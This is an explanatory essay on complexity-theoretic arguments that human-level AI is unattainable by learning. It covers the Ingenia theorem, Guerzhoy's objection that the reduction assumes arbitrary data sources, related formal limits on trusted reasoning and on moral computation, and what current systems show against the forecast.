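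### The AI-by-Learning problem

The argument starts with an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a program that behaves like a person. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows, each pairing a situation with something a human did in it. The data contain no errors or bias, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits and a behaviour is a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that humans might show in situation s. Given a source of examples and a number K, the AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program A of at most K bits such that

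Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The learner only has to succeed with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, but neither may shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

This standard is very low. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, of which eight are acceptable in each situation, so guessing succeeds 0.78% of the time. If situations have 1,000 bits and both margins are 1/n, the program has to succeed only 0.88% of the time, and the learner has to find such a program in only one attempt out of 1,000. Van Rooij and colleagues chose these generous terms so that any difficulty they proved would be a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

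### The Ingenia theorem

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be NP-hard in 2022. The input is a source of n-bit strings with yes-or-no labels, together with a number k. One of two cases holds, and the task is to tell which:

- Some fast program of at most k bits always gives the right label.
- No program of at most k bits, however slow, does noticeably better than a coin toss.

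Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast learner for AI-by-Learning would also solve this problem:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K = k.
2. Run the learner many times. If each run has a 1% chance of finding a program that is right 51% of the time, the chance that 500 runs all fail is below 1%.
3. Test every resulting program on fresh examples. With about 220,000 examples, a program that is right 51% of the time almost certainly stands out from 500 that are right half the time.
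4. If some program beats chance, the first case holds. Otherwise the second does.

A fast learner would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem, which almost no theorists think is possible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

The reduction needs the limit on program length. In the second case, a program longer than k bits might still predict the labels well, so a learner that ignored the limit wouldn't reveal which case holds. If the learner may return a program much longer than necessary, the evidence for hardness comes from cryptographic assumptions instead.

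Van Rooij and colleagues add that scaling up would take an astronomical number of examples as well as astronomical time, but the claim about examples doesn't follow from the theorem. If some k-bit program is always right, the finite-class bound shows that a number of examples proportional to k is enough, so the difficulty lies in finding the program.

Van Rooij and colleagues predict from the theorem that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of it, such as language or reasoning. They argue that developers build real systems with procedures that finish in a reasonable time, so these systems can't have solved the intractable problem. They call such systems "decoys". A decoy may seem human-like in casual use, but they expect rigorous tests to show that it isn't.

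### Guerzhoy's objection

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) claims that the argument is flawed because it uses one symbol for two different sources of examples. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, the symbol stands for human behaviour, but in the reduction it stands for whatever source the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. The only condition on that source is that a fast program can generate it. The proof in the appendix therefore needs a learner that works "regardless of the distribution". A learner that works on human behaviour might fail on those other sources, in which case it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

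The proof shows that no fast learner succeeds on every efficiently generated source. Theorists have known similar results since the 1980s, and the cipher examples illustrate them. The proof doesn't show whether human behaviour is one of the sources that are hard to learn.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would apply equally to tasks known to be learnable. Nothing in the proof depends on the examples being human behaviour, so we can replace them with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The same steps would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it well since 2012. The proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is plainly an easy task. Guerzhoy includes this second example to answer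 the objection that the networks somehow succeeded at an intractable task.

The low bar makes the problem worse. Suppose the situations are requests for a letter of condolence. Nearly all strings of 2,000 characters are gibberish, so random guessing would almost never produce an acceptable letter. A program that always returned the same conventional letter would clear the bar if that letter were acceptable for one request in 100. If the theorem applied to human letter-writing, even this program would be infeasible to find.

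Guerzhoy draws a comparison with SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-hard, but there is a fast method for formulas built entirely from conditions on at most two variables, so anyone who claims that a particular formula is hard has to examine that formula. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier by assuming perfect data and setting a low standard for success, but harder by allowing the data to come from any source, so their result is not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

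### What a repaired proof would need

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and nobody has one. Guerzhoy notes that the real distribution is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the images they see have regularities that random pixels lack. One could still try to prove that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, but van Rooij and colleagues don't.

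The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias. No single distribution can be intractable for every possible learner, because one of them ignores the data and prints the right program. So a theorem about human behaviour would have to cover a family of distributions that humans might have had, or restrict the learners. A suitable bias can help a lot in practice. For example, the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a structure designed for images. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find an equally good bias for human-level AI, but the theorem doesn't establish that they will fail to find one.

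Another possible repair is to find a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can encrypt messages with pen and paper, and no system can learn to predict the encrypted text without the key. But other people can't predict it either, so a system that fails at this could still have human-level ability. If the data include the written steps of the encryption, the task may become easy, as it does when a learner sees each step of a Turing machine's computation. And if people only carry out algorithms that somebody has already programmed, the code may be in the training data.

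Even if one part of human behaviour were hard to learn, the theorem as it stands still wouldn't follow. If 1% of situations involved ciphers, a program could fail on all of them and still beat chance overall. A repaired theorem would have to require success on every part of human behaviour, which is much more than van Rooij and colleagues require.

### Later formal work

Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct answer to the objection. Their formal problem does restrict the source to what a fast program can generate, which is reasonable if human minds are fast programs. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction still allows sources that look nothing like human behaviour, such as ones that produce gibberish or the output of cryptographic functions. In 2026, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which shares authors with the original paper, repeated the theorem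 as an established result and predicted that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. It doesn't discuss the objection. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's critique the same year.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts well-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve. Human-level language might be uncomputable, too slow to compute, impossible for the models' networks to represent, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, or not a computation at all. A surprising number of the arguments are about learning. Those that Guerzhoy could state precisely are still far from proven, usually because too little is known about human cognition or because the available theorems cover only the worst case.

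Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a different formal limit in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. They show that no system that judges whether programs halt on every input can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, even if it may answer "don't know". The system is accurate if its answers other than "don't know" are never wrong, trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every case that a person can solve with a proof.

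Their proof constructs a program G, which receives a program P and a record of the system's work on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, G runs P on the same input and then outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise G stops at once. If the system is accurate, G always halts, so people who trust the system can prove that G always halts. But the system can never give that verdict about G. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of the verdict, and G would have to output something different from its own output.

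This result is sound, but it has little bearing on learning from data, because it applies however the system was built. It also requires perfect accuracy, so it does not cover a system that is occasionally wrong, as human experts are. If human reasoning is a computation, the same construction also applies to a perfectly accurate person whom others trust.

### Human learners as a counterexample

Children learn to behave like humans largely by observing other people, and they learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, which suggests that learning human behaviour is feasible. The usual reply is that children are born with some of what they need. Noam Chomsky, for example, has long argued that they learn language quickly because much of its structure is innate. Evolution supplied that structure, so a child's few years of experience are only a small part of the total learning.

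This reply supports the forecast but not the theorem. It supports the forecast because engineers don't have the child's method and would have to find it or a substitute. In the theorem, however, Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, and van Rooij and colleagues accept that the mind is a computation. The allowed methods therefore include one with the child's innate structure built in, which works in a few years. The comparison is imperfect, because children also act, ask questions and get answers, whereas Dr. Ingenia only receives examples.

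The innate part may not be very large. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of 2 bits each, about a tenth of the storage needed for the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. This isn't a complete count, because a genome does nothing without a cell to read it. Still, it suggests that the difficulty was in finding the right bits, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years.

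Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. Suppose that producing organisms with human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. A physical process on Earth produced them anyway, so either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Perhaps the unlikely thing did happen, and we wouldn't be here to notice if it hadn't. Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such a coincidence. Another possibility is that this particular problem is tractable even if P ≠ NP, which fits Guerzhoy's objection to the theorem.

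But evolution didn't have to solve Dr. Ingenia's problem. It had no human behaviour to copy, and any organism that survived was good enough. Producing something of a certain kind can be much easier than reproducing a given example. A computer can generate a random AES key instantly, but it can't feasibly find the key someone else is using. The existence of humans shows that a physical process can produce human-level ability. It doesn't show that people can recover that ability from records of behaviour, or what resources that would take.

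Developers don't have to copy humans, because a system could reach human-level ability without being human-like. For example, a system that learns to prove theorems by submitting attempts to a proof checker gets information that isn't in any sample of human behaviour, and its proofs can be correct without resembling a mathematician's. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" together.

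### The computational complexity of ethics

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies the same tools to moral judgement. It examines the problems an agent faces under three families of moral theory: consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes; deontology, which judges them by rules and duties; and virtue ethics, which judges them by the character they express. Most of these problems are intractable, and some are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

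One difficulty is that actions can interact. Suppose a hospital wants to choose, from 60 proposed rules, the set that would help patients most, and some rules undermine others. There are 2^60 combinations, and a computer that assessed a billion per second would need about 37 years to assess them all. Other difficulties come from uncertainty about causes, other people's strategies and the meaning of moral terms.

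As with SAT, the difficulty depends on the structure of the case. If the 60 rules fall into ten groups of six, and rules interact only within their own group, the hospital can choose the best combination for each group separately, which takes 640 assessments instead of 2^60.

Stenseke's conclusion is much weaker than that of van Rooij and colleagues, and better supported. It rules out a machine that always finds the best action, but not one that finds good actions quickly. A condolence letter, for example, doesn't have to be the best one possible. The same limits apply to people, and Stenseke suggests that they should constrain what a moral theory can reasonably require of anyone. The analysis takes the moral theory as given, so it doesn't address the disagreement between nurses and bereaved people about what a good letter is.

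### What current systems refute

Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that no system built in the near future would have even one substantive human capacity, and they named problem-solving and reasoning among those capacities. The abilities of systems in late 2026 are strong evidence against this forecast. Models now design some AI experiments more efficiently than the best of the experts tested, and professionals often rate the models' work as highly as a colleague's. These systems learned largely from data, in training that finished within months.

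Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who finds a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. That is sometimes true. For instance, models have given very different verdicts on the same pair of research proposals when only the order changed. But unless "human-like" is defined in advance, any success can be attributed to a weak test, and no evidence could count against the forecast.

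None of this refutes the theorem about arbitrary sources, because no current system learns every function that a fast program can compute, and AI progress gives no reason to expect one that will. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees.

The warning to cognitive scientists doesn't depend on the theorem either. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, so a model that matches people's answers may work differently from a mind. The essay *What cognitive science can learn from AI* is more optimistic and suggests that we can learn from AI systems how much experience a learner needs and how rich it must be. Settling that disagreement will take evidence about how people and models reach their answers, which hardness proofs and high test scores don't provide.
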